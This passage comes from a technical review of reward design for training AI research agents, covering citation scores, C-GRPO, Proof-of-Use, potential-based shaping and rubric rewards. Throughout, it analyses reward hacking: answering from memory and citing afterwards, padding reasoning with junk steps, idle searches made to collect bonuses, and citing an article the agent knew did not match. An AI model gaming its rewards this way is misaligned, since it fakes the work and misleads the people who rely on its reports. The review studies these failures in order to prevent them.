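| Uncited statistic | 0 | 1 | 0 |
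| Uncited transition to the next topic | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.67. If every identifier is genuine, the citation score is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.80.

This score is far better than a count of citation marks, but it can still be inflated. An answer that attaches real but useless snippets to every sentence scores 0.4. Sentences that need no citation raise the average, so adding four more transitions to the example would lift its score from 0.80 to 0.90. Copying a source word for word also makes support easy to establish. Shao and colleagues note that such copying can inflate citation precision, and they rely on the rubric to penalize it.

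In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted the same score for an agent of the same size and printed the grader's instructions. Under those instructions, a snippet partly supports a claim if it backs more than half of it, and is relevant if it backs some key points. Any snippet that earns a mark for support must therefore also be relevant, so the precision mark almost never changes the result. Surplus citations go unpenalized too, because the grader reads all the snippets for a claim together, and an irrelevant one does not lower the score if it accompanies a good one.

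Zhu and colleagues also changed the part of the score that checks identifiers. It now discounts trivially short cited passages and gives small bonuses for spreading citations through the text and for citing up to six distinct sources. The bonus for distinct sources is worth at most 0.016 of the total reward, but GRPO can magnify it when drafts are otherwise equal. The source bonus also brings back a capped version of the citation count that the rest of the score was meant to replace.

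Both agents cite much better after training. Zhu and colleagues compared their citation precision and recall, measured as percentages, on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools, the starting point for both | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after 1,000 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 |
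| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DeepRubric before reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric after 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |

The one direct comparison does not support crediting the citation score for these gains. Shao and colleagues split a training run into two branches, one with the citation score and one without it, and the two performed comparably. They conclude that the improvement came from the rubric. In their main run, they turned the citation score off after 650 steps.

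### Evidence that connects to the answer

Scoring every claim in a text cannot show what the text left out. The agent that skipped Kingston could have cited each of its few sentences perfectly. Zhang and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, instead start from the question and measure how much of it the agent established, a method they call Citation-aware Rubric Rewards.

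Before training, a language model splits each question into single-fact statements, with placeholders for the entities the agent has to find. E0 stands for the answer, and E1, E2 and so on stand for the other hidden entities. The Kingston question would yield statements such as "E1 raises money for three health organisations, including E2", "E2 later occupied the site of a former religious college in E3", and "oversight of E8 passed to E0 in the early 1970s". A typical question yields about ten statements, and the list stays fixed throughout training. Each finished run goes through three checks.

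The first check tests whether the response names the entities, not whether the names are right. A grader reads the final response and writes down the name it gives for each placeholder, or nothing if it doesn't clearly give one. A statement passes only if the response names all of its entities. The shortcut answer never identified Kingston, the hospital or the charity, so every statement about them fails this check.

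The second check is for support. A program extracts the web addresses cited in the response and collects what the agent saw from each page during the run: search snippets, opened text and results of keyword searches within the page. Pages the agent cited but never retrieved contribute nothing. The grader then decides whether this material fully supports each surviving statement with the names filled in. Only the first 20 addresses count, so that an agent can't gain credit by citing everything it came across. The material goes into one pool, so a statement can pass even if the response attached the relevant citation to a different sentence.

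The third check tests whether each supported statement connects to the answer. It uses a graph whose nodes are the named entities and the supported statements, with a line joining each statement to every entity in it. The program starts at the answer and moves to each supported statement that mentions it, then to the other entities in those statements, and so on until it reaches nothing new. Suppose a run establishes that the Thousand Islands Parkway passed to the commission, that the parkway was once part of Highway 401, and that a Kingston hospital moved into a former college, but fails to support the statements about the bus station, which link Kingston to the highway. The search then reaches the first two facts but not the third. If the question contains ten statements, the run scores 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2.

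The last check mattered more than the first. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the agents learned to collect entities that fitted isolated statements but had nothing to do with the answer.

### Evidence counts only when the answer is right

Zhang and colleagues combine this score with a check of the final answer in a version of GRPO that they call C-GRPO. If C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the share of statements that pass all three checks, then

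reward = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × (E ÷ the highest E in the group)

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however good its evidence. A right answer gets 0.7 with no evidence and 1 with the best evidence in its group. The evidence term matters most when all eight runs in a group find the right answer. Plain GRPO learns nothing from such a group because the rewards are identical, whereas C-GRPO moves the policy toward the runs with the most complete evidence. But the standard is relative, so a run that establishes only two statements out of ten gets full credit if no other run in the group does better.

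The experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Both learned to imitate 832 successful runs by a stronger model, then trained on 2,234 synthetic questions. During training, a run could use at most 64,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of difficult search questions, with that limit doubled. It also shows scores on DeepResearch Bench, where agents write full reports and a language model grades them.

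| Model | Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Imitation only | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 33.8 |
| 4B | Plain GRPO | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 34.8 |
| 4B | C-GRPO | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 37.5 |
| 30B | Imitation only | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |
| 30B | Plain GRPO | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 39.3 |
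| 30B | C-GRPO | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 42.0 |

Averaged over the search benchmarks, C-GRPO beat plain GRPO by 8.0 points at 4B and 6.0 at 30B. Plain GRPO left both models slightly worse on average than imitation alone. At the training limit of 64,000 tokens, plain GRPO had improved on imitation, and C-GRPO's lead was smaller, at 5.1 and 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the habits agents learned under each reward. Agents trained with plain GRPO made fewer and fewer tool calls as they found shortcuts that worked within a tight limit, and they gained little when the limit was raised. Under C-GRPO, the number of calls fell at first and then rose steadily.

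The evidence improved less than the accuracy. On a set of BrowseComp questions with an average of 10.1 statements, the 30B agent connected 4.5 statements to its answer before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after plain GRPO and 5.2 after C-GRPO. Although C-GRPO trained the agent for complete evidence, the agent still left about half of each question unproven.

In experiments with the 4B model, the results depended a lot on the details. I averaged the results over the four search benchmarks, again at the doubled limit.

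| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| C-GRPO | 36.6 |
| Without the check for names | 34.3 |
| Without the check for a connection to the answer | 31.9 |
| Evidence weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 30.8 |
| Evidence weight of 0.5 | 32.4 |
| Evidence credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |
| Imitation only | 30.3 |

Rewarding wrong answers for their evidence did more damage than removing either check. Right answers are rare early in training, so a run with a wrong answer but good citations can score above its group's average, and training then reinforces it.

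One objection is that the statements come from synthetic questions built by linking known facts. A request to compare a city's options for flood defence contains no such facts to extract, and much of the work is deciding what the report should establish. Zhang and colleagues concede that the method may not transfer directly to open-ended questions, but they point to DeepResearch Bench, where agents trained only on short-answer questions also wrote better reports. This result is encouraging, but the benchmark's scores cover comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability, not whether the cited sources support the claims.

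The method also checks only facts that were already in the question, so an agent can surround them with invented detail without penalty. Shao and colleagues' score has the opposite gap. A reward for reports would probably need to combine the two measures.

### Does the answer depend on the evidence?

An agent can pass every check described so far by answering from memory and then searching for pages that support the answer. Ma and colleagues designed Proof-of-Use to prevent this kind of tool-call hacking, in which the reasoning and the answer do not depend on what the tools returned.

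DeepResearcher's tool calls narrowed during training. After Ma and colleagues retrained it with more tools, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and 3.2% were to the tool for reading the pages it had found. When they replaced the text returned by a tool with the single word "content", DeepResearcher planned its next step as though the tool had returned something useful.

Proof-of-Use makes the agent declare which tool results it is using. After each tool call, its next block of reasoning must open with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the results were helpful and must list the identifiers of the helpful items. A program gives the step +1 if the declaration is well formed, internally consistent, and names only items that the tool returned, and −1 otherwise. These checks cover the first two tests of a citation.

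The fourth test uses the probability that the model gives to the verdict "yes". Suppose the agent calls its results helpful with a probability of 0.9. The training program swaps the cited text for snippets on an unrelated topic and measures the probability again. If it falls to 0.2, the agent earns 0.7. If it falls only to 0.85, the agent earns 0.05, since its verdict evidently depended little on the text. When the verdict was "no", the program instead replaces one result with a passage, written by a language model, that looks relevant to the question. The agent then earns the increase in its probability of "yes". The test covers one randomly chosen step per run and reuses stored calculations for everything before the altered text, so it takes far less computation than repeating the run.

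A third component scores the final answer. Early in training, it mostly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer, as judged by a language model. As the agent gets more answers right, the weight shifts toward correctness. The total reward is the average of the three components, and a run with faulty formatting gets −1.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. On seven question sets, the resulting agent was 4 to 11 points more accurate than DeepResearcher with the same tools, as graded by a language model. The gain was 10.6 points on one of the two training sets and 4.2 on the smallest of the other sets. The agent also lost less accuracy when Ma and colleagues added a useless tool during a test on biomedical questions. Its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9% to 31.8%. When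 the tool returned the word "content", the agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool.

The comparison somewhat overstates the reward's benefit, because Ma and colleagues' agent first learned from demonstrations by GPT-5 and DeepResearcher did not. The demonstrations alone produced a weak agent, so the later training mattered, but a fairer comparison would have been with an agent trained by plain GRPO after the same demonstrations. Some of the gains also shrink or vanish when measured by word overlap with the reference answer.

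More seriously, the altered text tests only whether the agent changes its declaration about whether a result is helpful. The agent could learn to do that accurately while still answering from memory. Ma and colleagues' own definition requires a change in the reasoning or the final answer, but they report accuracy and patterns of tool use, not how often answers change when the evidence does. The word "content" is also an easy test. Altering a date or name in an otherwise normal page would better show whether the agent was reading.

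Proof-of-Use also gives credit to wrong answers, which Zhang and colleagues found harmful. In late training, a wrong run with flawless declarations and a sensitivity of 0.7 would earn (1 + 0.7 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.57. A right run with half its declarations faulty and a sensitivity of 0.1 would earn (0 + 0.1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.37. This did not wreck training, possibly because Ma and colleagues' agent answers most of the questions in its training sets correctly. Zhang and colleagues trace the harm to groups with few right answers.

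### When the grader or the source is wrong

Most of these rewards rely on a language model to decide whether a page supports a claim. Zhang and colleagues reviewed one such grader's verdicts by hand for ten runs. The grader was right about 97.7% of 128 entities and 95.1% of 164 statements. Even at that accuracy, if the errors were independent, about four in ten runs with ten statements would contain at least one wrong verdict on support. The runs came from the policy before reinforcement learning. Training then favours whatever the grader wrongly accepts, so the error rate could rise as the policy improves.

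Support is also often a matter of degree. In the spy question, one clue is that the spy's husband blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The agent trained with C-GRPO found an article in which an old acquaintance recognised him in Shanghai. In its reasoning, the agent noted the mismatch but decided it could cite the article anyway. Zhang and colleagues present the case as fully solved.

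A page can also support a claim and be false. That answer relies on a fan-edited wiki for much of the husband's career and on a personal blog for the episode in Shanghai. The reward does not distinguish these sources from the magazine review the answer cites for the journalist. With synthetic questions, the known answer limits the damage, because an agent misled by a bad page usually gets the answer wrong and gets no reward. A report on an open question has no known answer to provide this check.

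Demanding that the answer depend on its sources can make this worse. If someone altered a page to say that Paris is the capital of Belgium, a good agent would distrust the page and keep its answer, but a strict test of dependence would penalize it. Proof-of-Use comes close to rewarding the wrong response, because the passages it inserts after a "no" verdict don't have to be true, and the agent gets a higher reward the more readily it accepts them as helpful.

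## The view that the reward should credit completed stages of the work

An agent produces a report by planning, searching, drafting and revising, and a single score for the finished text gives little information about which of these went wrong. GRPO rewards or penalizes a run as a whole, so training makes a productive search less likely if the agent then wrote a poor report, and makes an outline that the agent ignored more likely if the report turned out well. Some researchers would therefore reward the stages themselves.

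Success is also rare on long tasks. If an agent writes an acceptable report once in a hundred attempts, and only acceptable reports are rewarded, all the drafts in a group of eight fail 92% of the time. The policy then learns nothing from their identical scores. Li and Ng (2025) argue in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that right-or-wrong rewards make training unstable because most updates are zero and the few others are large. With a reward for each supported partial answer, the policy could learn from runs that fail as a whole.

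### A bonus for every step

The obvious design adds a fixed bonus for each step, which can reward idle steps more than finished work. If a finished report earns 1 and each search earns 0.1, an agent that runs thirty idle searches and writes nothing earns 3.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a small model trained on mathematics problems learned to raise its reward by adding empty steps. They rewarded correct answers and added a score for each reasoning step from a process reward model, which estimates whether the steps so far are correct. In one solution, the trained model wrote five plausible steps, such as "Understand pattern", and then a long run of steps containing a single word or an emoji. The junk steps shown in the example scored 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the total came to 146.42. Models trained this way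 solved fewer problems than models rewarded only for correct answers. Later studies collected in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) found similar padding, as well as solutions with extremely few steps.

Letting the agent collect each stage's bonus only once stops the repetition. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route earns the most. For example, an agent can write an outline to collect the bonus and then ignore the outline.

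### A bonus for progress

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a safer bonus in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a potential, Φ, a number for how far the work has come. Each step then earns

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where the state is everything the agent has gathered and written so far, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards slightly less weight. With γ at 1, which is reasonable for a single report, the bonus is the change in the potential.

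Suppose someone has divided a question into five sub-questions, and Φ is the share that the agent has answered with supporting evidence.

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search answers one sub-question | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| A search finds nothing new | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A page answers two more sub-questions | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| The agent discards a finding with a bad source | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
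| The agent finds a better source for it | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| The agent submits the report | 0.6 | 0, by rule | −0.6 |

The bonuses telescope, meaning that the intermediate values cancel when added:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = Φ_T − Φ₀

An agent would get no reward for thirty idle searches. It would also gain nothing by repeatedly deleting and restoring the same finding, because the losses and gains would cancel. Delta, one of the remedies that Gao and colleagues tested, uses the same cancellation. It replaces each step's score with the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so the total can't grow with the number of steps.

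### Why shaping cannot make a stage compulsory

The last row of the table takes back everything the agent earned for its research, as the theorem requires. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that in tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every final state. The bonuses for a whole run then add up to −Φ₀, which depends only on where the run started. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on controlling the software around language models, states that for runs of fixed length, the shaped objective equals the original minus a constant, so the same policies are best under both. This holds even when the potential is a poor measure of progress.

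This guarantee also means that shaping can't correct the final grader's mistake if the grader can't tell researched work from invention. For example, two agents' reports might both get a final score of 0.8, even though one agent answered all five sub-questions with evidence and the other did no research and wrote from memory. Φ starts and ends at 0 for both agents, so both earn 0.8 in total.

Shaping gives the agent bonuses along the way, so it learns soon after a useful search that the search helped, instead of waiting for the final score. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several learning algorithms, an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as an agent that has no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its estimates of future reward. The bonuses therefore act like a head start, though how much they help varies.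 In a test on a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed.

With GRPO, even the head start can disappear. All drafts in a group answer the same prompt and start from the same state, so their bonuses have the same total. If the developer adds the bonuses to each draft's single score, subtracting the group's mean removes them. They can affect training only if the program assigns credit to individual steps. *PGPO* (2026) does this by making the change in estimated potential at each step part of that step's advantage. But such adaptations depart from the theorem's conditions. *TACO* (2026), which uses a similar bonus for agents with tools, calls the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

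To make a stage count permanently, the developer has to change the objective. One way is to leave out the final deduction. The researched report in the example would then earn 1.8 and the report from memory 0.8, while idle searches would still earn nothing. Another way is to withhold the reward for the report until the agent has completed the stage. Either way, the measure of progress becomes part of the goal, so an agent can gain by exploiting flaws in that measure. For example, an agent that writes its own list of sub-questions can reach Φ = 1 by asking and answering one trivial question.

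### Rewarding tool use in O-Researcher

*O-Researcher* (2026), from the AI agent team at the electronics company OPPO, describes a report-writing agent with a permanent reward for its search stage. The model first imitates research runs by a group of cooperating agents, then trains with GRPO on

reward = 0.6 × quality + 0.2 × tool use + 0.2 × format

before a final rescaling. A language model judges quality, and a program checks that the agent has closed its formatting tags and marked a final answer. For tool use, the program takes N, the smaller of the number of searches and the number of page openings. The tool score is

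- 0 if N is below 2
- (N − 2) ÷ 6 if N is from 2 to 8
- −1 if N is above 8.

| Searches | Pages opened | N | Tool score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 30 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | −1 |

The formula rewards searching and opening pages regardless of what a search returned, whether a page was relevant, or whether the report used it. An agent can't earn the bonus through searches alone, because the formula uses the smaller of the two counts, and the cap prevents the runaway totals that Gao and colleagues observed. But an agent can still earn the full bonus with eight pointless searches and eight pointless page openings.

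The incentive can outweigh a difference in quality. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the format is correct. A report of quality 0.9 based on two searches and two pages receives a reward of 0.74, while a report of quality 0.7 based on eight of each receives 0.82. The rule also penalizes going above eight on both counts, which discourages thorough work on questions that need many searches and many pages. Subtracting a small amount for every tool call, as some search rewards do, has a similar problem, since it penalizes useful calls as much as idle ones.

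During training, searches rose gradually and page openings rose more. The OPPO team takes this as a sign of deeper evidence gathering, but the formula would produce the same trend whether or not the pages were useful. On DeepResearch Bench, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 44.3% for the original model to 29.1% after imitation, then rose to 32.0% after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the number of effective citations rose from about 9 to 23 and then to 26, and the overall report score rose from 33.4 to 46.2 and then to 48.5. Reinforcement learning thus recovered a little of the accuracy lost during imitation, but it is hard to credit the reward's design for this, because no term of the reward depends on whether a citation supports its claim.

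### Rewarding each skill in AgentCPM-Report

The rewards in *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) depend much more on the results of each stage. The agent, an open model with 8 billion parameters, can take five actions: write an outline, search, write a section, expand a section into subsections, and stop. It first learns to imitate runs by a much larger teacher model, then practises these actions separately.

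| Action | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Outline or expansion | Two to seven sections, clear and logical structure, reliable content |
| Search | Overlap between the retrieved documents and a reference set |
| Section | 100 to 2,000 tokens, up to 12 citations, relevance, coverage, depth, novelty, claims that match their sources, overlap with reference citations |
| Stopping | A decision to stop or continue that matches the reference |

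Training each action separately removes the incentive for needless searches, because rewards do not add up over a run. The policy generates eight versions of one action in the same situation, and training compares only those eight.

The teacher model was poor at detecting when a report was finished, so the AgentCPM team forced it to keep expanding each report, up to twelve times. They scored the drafts along the way and used the highest-scoring one as the reference for when to stop.

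A final phase drops the stage rewards. The agent writes whole reports, and a language model scores them for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and adherence to instructions. The table shows scores after each phase on DeepResearch Bench and DeepConsult, a set of business questions.

| Training so far | DeepResearch Bench | DeepConsult | Expansions per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 46.73 | 6.04 | 4.44 |
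| Stage rewards | 48.81 | 6.06 | 8.88 |
| Whole-report reward | 50.11 | 6.60 | 8.63 |

The stage rewards produced more of the improvement on DeepResearch Bench than the final whole-report phase did, but almost none of it on DeepConsult. No run skipped the stage rewards, so the experiment can't show whether the whole-report phase would have worked as well without them.

The extra expansions were probably useful. When the team forced the trained agent to expand its report a fixed number of times, scores rose until about nine expansions and then levelled off. Language models scored the reports, though, and may have favoured longer ones.

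The final reward also has no term for factual support, so it does not directly reward any habit of careful citation that the agent learned from the stage rewards. It uses the same four qualities that DeepResearch Bench measures, which helps explain the gain on that benchmark.

### Taking the stage rewards away

AgentCPM-Report drops its stage rewards at a fixed point, and an experiment on video editing suggests why this may be wise. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to carry out four stages of making film trailers. They rewarded the finished product, and in some runs added a language model's score for each turn. The program compared each turn's score with scores at the same turn in other attempts, so the agent could not inflate the total just by taking extra turns.

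At first, the turn scores helped the agent use its tools better and look at the footage more. But because their weight stayed constant, the agent later began to reason at excessive length and make redundant tool calls. Its turn scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks. On three of the four kinds of task, it ended up doing worse than an agent trained on results alone.

Zhao and colleagues kept the turn scores at full weight for the first 20 of 50 updates, reduced the weight to zero over the next ten, and trained on results alone after that. The average score on new tasks was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on results alone and 0.284 for the untrained model. Most of the advantage came from tasks that involved adding sound and transitions, which were the longest and took more than 60 turns on average. The score on these tasks was 0.293 with fading turn scores, 0.239 with constant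 ones and 0.201 with none. Turn scores added little on the shorter tasks.

The test covered 81 tasks from six films, and video editing differs from report writing. But a research agent's run can be just as long, and the result fits the theory above. A stage reward that fades to zero can guide early learning without changing the final objective.

### Evidence that checking the steps helps

Li and Ng score the reasoning as well as the answer. Their training questions come with relevant Wikipedia passages, and a checker gives each sentence of reasoning +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. They add the average of these scores to a reward of 1 for a right answer. A run with a right answer and ten sentences of reasoning, six supported and one contradicted, gets 1 + (6 − 1) ÷ 10, or 1.5. Because of the averaging, adding neutral sentences lowers the reward of a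 mostly supported run.

The method also adjusts the credit for individual sentences. It makes the tokens of a contradicted sentence less likely even if the run beats its group's average, and the tokens of a supported sentence more likely even if the run falls below that average.

After training on 2,000 such questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 48.0% to 83.0% on a test of telling correct answers from invented ones, and from 38.2% to 58.4% on a test of giving truthful answers. These gains include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. In a direct comparison on two benchmarks, the method outperformed both GRPO with a reward for answers alone and GRPO with the combined reward but no credit for single sentences.

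Under this scheme, a run with a wrong answer and perfectly supported sentences receives a reward of 1, the same as a run with a right answer and no net support. Zhang and colleagues found that crediting evidence for wrong answers did harm, and their C-GRPO gives no reward to a wrong answer, even a well-supported one. The two results may not conflict, because Li and Ng's agent is given its evidence rather than having to search for it.

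The clearest evidence about skipped steps comes from mathematics. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. In one example, a model was asked to find every pair of functions satisfying an equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked the case n = 1, and declared the problem solved.

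Memorization probably explains many of these leaps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with such leaps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed solution.

Their remedy, the Rubric Reward Model, scores the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric for that problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the rubrics, and a small model learns to reproduce Gemini's scores. Mang and colleagues trained one model on this score and another on correct answers alone, then gave both 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The first model produced at least one soundly reasoned solution for 62.6% of the problems, and the second for 26.7%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about eleven. Unsupported leaps across the tests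 fell from 175 to 50.

Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Gemini also judged whether the final solutions were sound, but human checks agreed well with its verdicts and found no bias toward the new method.

This evidence supports checking the process, but it supports separate stage rewards only indirectly. The Rubric Reward Model gives one score to a complete solution, and it detected flawed solutions better than an existing process reward model that scored individual steps.

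### What carries over to prose

An agent that remembers an answer and adds citations afterwards is doing much the same as a model that gives a remembered number instead of working it out. A reward for the final text can reinforce both behaviors.

The checks are harder to transfer to research reports. A proof step is valid if it follows from the earlier steps, but a paragraph can be shallow or badly placed without being invalid. A search may also have been the right one to run even if it finds nothing. Mang and colleagues could discard any problem where Gemini's solution disagreed with the known answer, but an open research question has no known answer that could reveal a bad rubric. Li and Ng's sentence scores need trustworthy evidence from the start, but an agent writing a report gathers that evidence itself, so a poor search can make false sentences look supported.

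### When a better route skips a stage

Rewarding fixed stages can penalize a better way of reaching the same result. The search reward in AgentCPM-Report measures overlap with reference documents, so an equally good source outside that set adds nothing to the reward. An agent that answers a question from one authoritative document may need only one search and no outline, but O-Researcher's formula would give it no credit for tool use.

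The AgentCPM team similarly criticizes agents that fix their outline before writing, because writers often discover gaps only while drafting. With an untrained large model, letting the outline change raised the overall score from 49.90 to 50.72 and the insight score by 1.19 points. These differences are small, but they suggest that rewarding an agent for following its original plan would be a mistake.

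Defenders of stage rewards can reply that the reward should depend on what the agent has established, whatever steps it took. If the reward is the share of sub-questions answered with evidence, an agent that answers a sub-question from one excellent source gets the same credit as one that uses ten mediocre sources. Mang and colleagues instruct Gemini to write rubrics that accept any valid method, though they concede that a fixed scorer may undervalue new kinds of valid reasoning. AgentCPM-Report's last phase uses no reference runs, so that the agent can depart from its teacher's methods.

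Even a list of sub-questions can be wrong, because research sometimes shows that the original question rests on a false premise. With true potential-based shaping, a bad list may slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best, whereas a permanent reward would keep pushing the agent to answer the wrong questions. Permanent rewards are therefore better suited to conditions that every acceptable report must meet, such as the agent having opened the pages it cites. Temporary rewards can guide how the agent does the research.

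## The view that the text should be graded against itemised criteria

A model can open every page it cites and support every sentence, and still write a poor report. It may bury the answer, leave two conflicting studies unreconciled, or explain a result in terms the reader can't follow. Search results can't confirm or rule out such flaws, so some researchers would give most of the weight to a grader's judgement of the text. Language models have known biases when asked to rate a whole report from 1 to 10, so these researchers have the grader answer several smaller questions instead, such as whether the report explains why the two studies disagree.

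The one-line abstract about fruit flies earned full marks on an itemised list, which is a problem for this view. The case for itemised grading therefore depends on what the criteria require, and much of the research is about writing better criteria.

### The formula

The usual reward for a text graded against a rubric is

reward = (weight of the criteria met + weight of the faults avoided) ÷ total weight

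*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, each worded as a fault the text avoids, have a weight of 0.9. The right-or-wrong reward for a mathematics problem is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion.

Suppose someone asks for a short report on whether a new drug lowers blood pressure. An invented rubric might have five items.

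| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Blank page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the average fall in blood pressure compared with placebo and cites the trial | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| States the trial's sample size and cites the trial | 0.7 | yes | yes | no |
| Names the commonest side effect and its frequency | 0.7 | yes | no | no |
| Compares the price with that of an existing drug | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
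| Avoids recommending the drug to patients the trial excluded | 0.9 | no | yes | yes |
| Reward | 3.6 in total | 2.7 ÷ 3.6 = 0.75 | 2.6 ÷ 3.6 = 0.72 | 0.9 ÷ 3.6 = 0.25 |

The blank page earns a quarter of the marks because it gives no bad advice. Draft A narrowly beats draft B because mentioning a side effect and a price earns slightly more marks than avoiding a dangerous recommendation.

Shao and colleagues use a different version of the formula for their research agent, DR Tulu. They subtract the weight of each fault in a text and divide by the weight of the positive criteria alone. Draft A then scores (2.7 − 0.9) ÷ 2.7, or 0.67, draft B scores 0.63 and the blank page scores 0. For any one prompt, the two versions differ only by a constant factor and a constant shift. Both cancel in GRPO, so the versions produce identical advantages, although this one looks stricter.

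Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without a formula, in which the grader reads the whole rubric, including the importance of each item, and gives the text a single score from 1 to 10.

### What the first experiments found

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. Language models from OpenAI turned each reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 items. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a small OpenAI model graded them against the rubric. GRPO then used the grades to update the policy.

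The main comparison was with a grader that scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative improvements over this of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond improvement is smaller but perhaps more persuasive, because that test is scored against known answers rather than rubrics.

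A second experiment, which used HealthBench's own prompts for training and kept 1,000 others for testing, shows more clearly where the gains came from.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Direct score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
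| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the grader either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about eight points. Deriving the rubric from a reference answer added another four. Gunjal and colleagues describe even the weakest rubric method as significantly better than a direct score with a reference, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points.

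Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the grader read the rubric and then gave one overall score. They found fixed weighted sums easier to interpret but brittle. This partly weakens the case for itemising. A list of criteria seems to help a grader judge the whole text, but adding up separate marks may lose something that an overall judgement keeps.

They also tested graders directly, using pairs of answers: one that medical practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered version of it. Rubrics helped graders of every size pick the approved answer, and helped the smallest ones most. That would matter for cost, because a training run needs a very large number of verdicts.

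In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) require each checklist item to be objective, so that a program or grader can verify it, and atomic, so that it covers one aspect of quality. They chose these properties because rewarding a bad response often does more harm in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one.

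A model can write a checklist from the instruction alone or after also seeing several candidate responses. GPT-4o compared the two kinds of checklist without being told which method produced each. It rated those written from the instruction alone as more natural, and those written with candidate responses as more objective, more atomic and better overall. Seeing real attempts presumably shows the checklist writer what can go wrong. But in early experiments, models trained to satisfy the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself, much as the abstract-writing model had done.

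Rubrics can be used alongside exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used exact checks for problems with known answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Training on both did better than training on either alone.

### Who should write the criteria?

Experts are the obvious people to write the rubrics, and HealthBench shows that they can. This is hard to scale because a training run may use thousands of prompts, and each one needs its own rubric from someone who knows the subject. In the experiment above, rubrics from a language model with access to reference answers did slightly better than rubrics from people. This suggests that a reference answer can supply the expertise, so an expert doesn't have to write the rubric. However, open research questions seldom have reference answers.

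A single fixed list of criteria performs badly when prompts differ, although it would take less work to produce. Gunjal and colleagues found that generic items such as "response is concise" did worse than prompt-specific rubrics because they missed what each prompt required.

#### Learning criteria from human preferences

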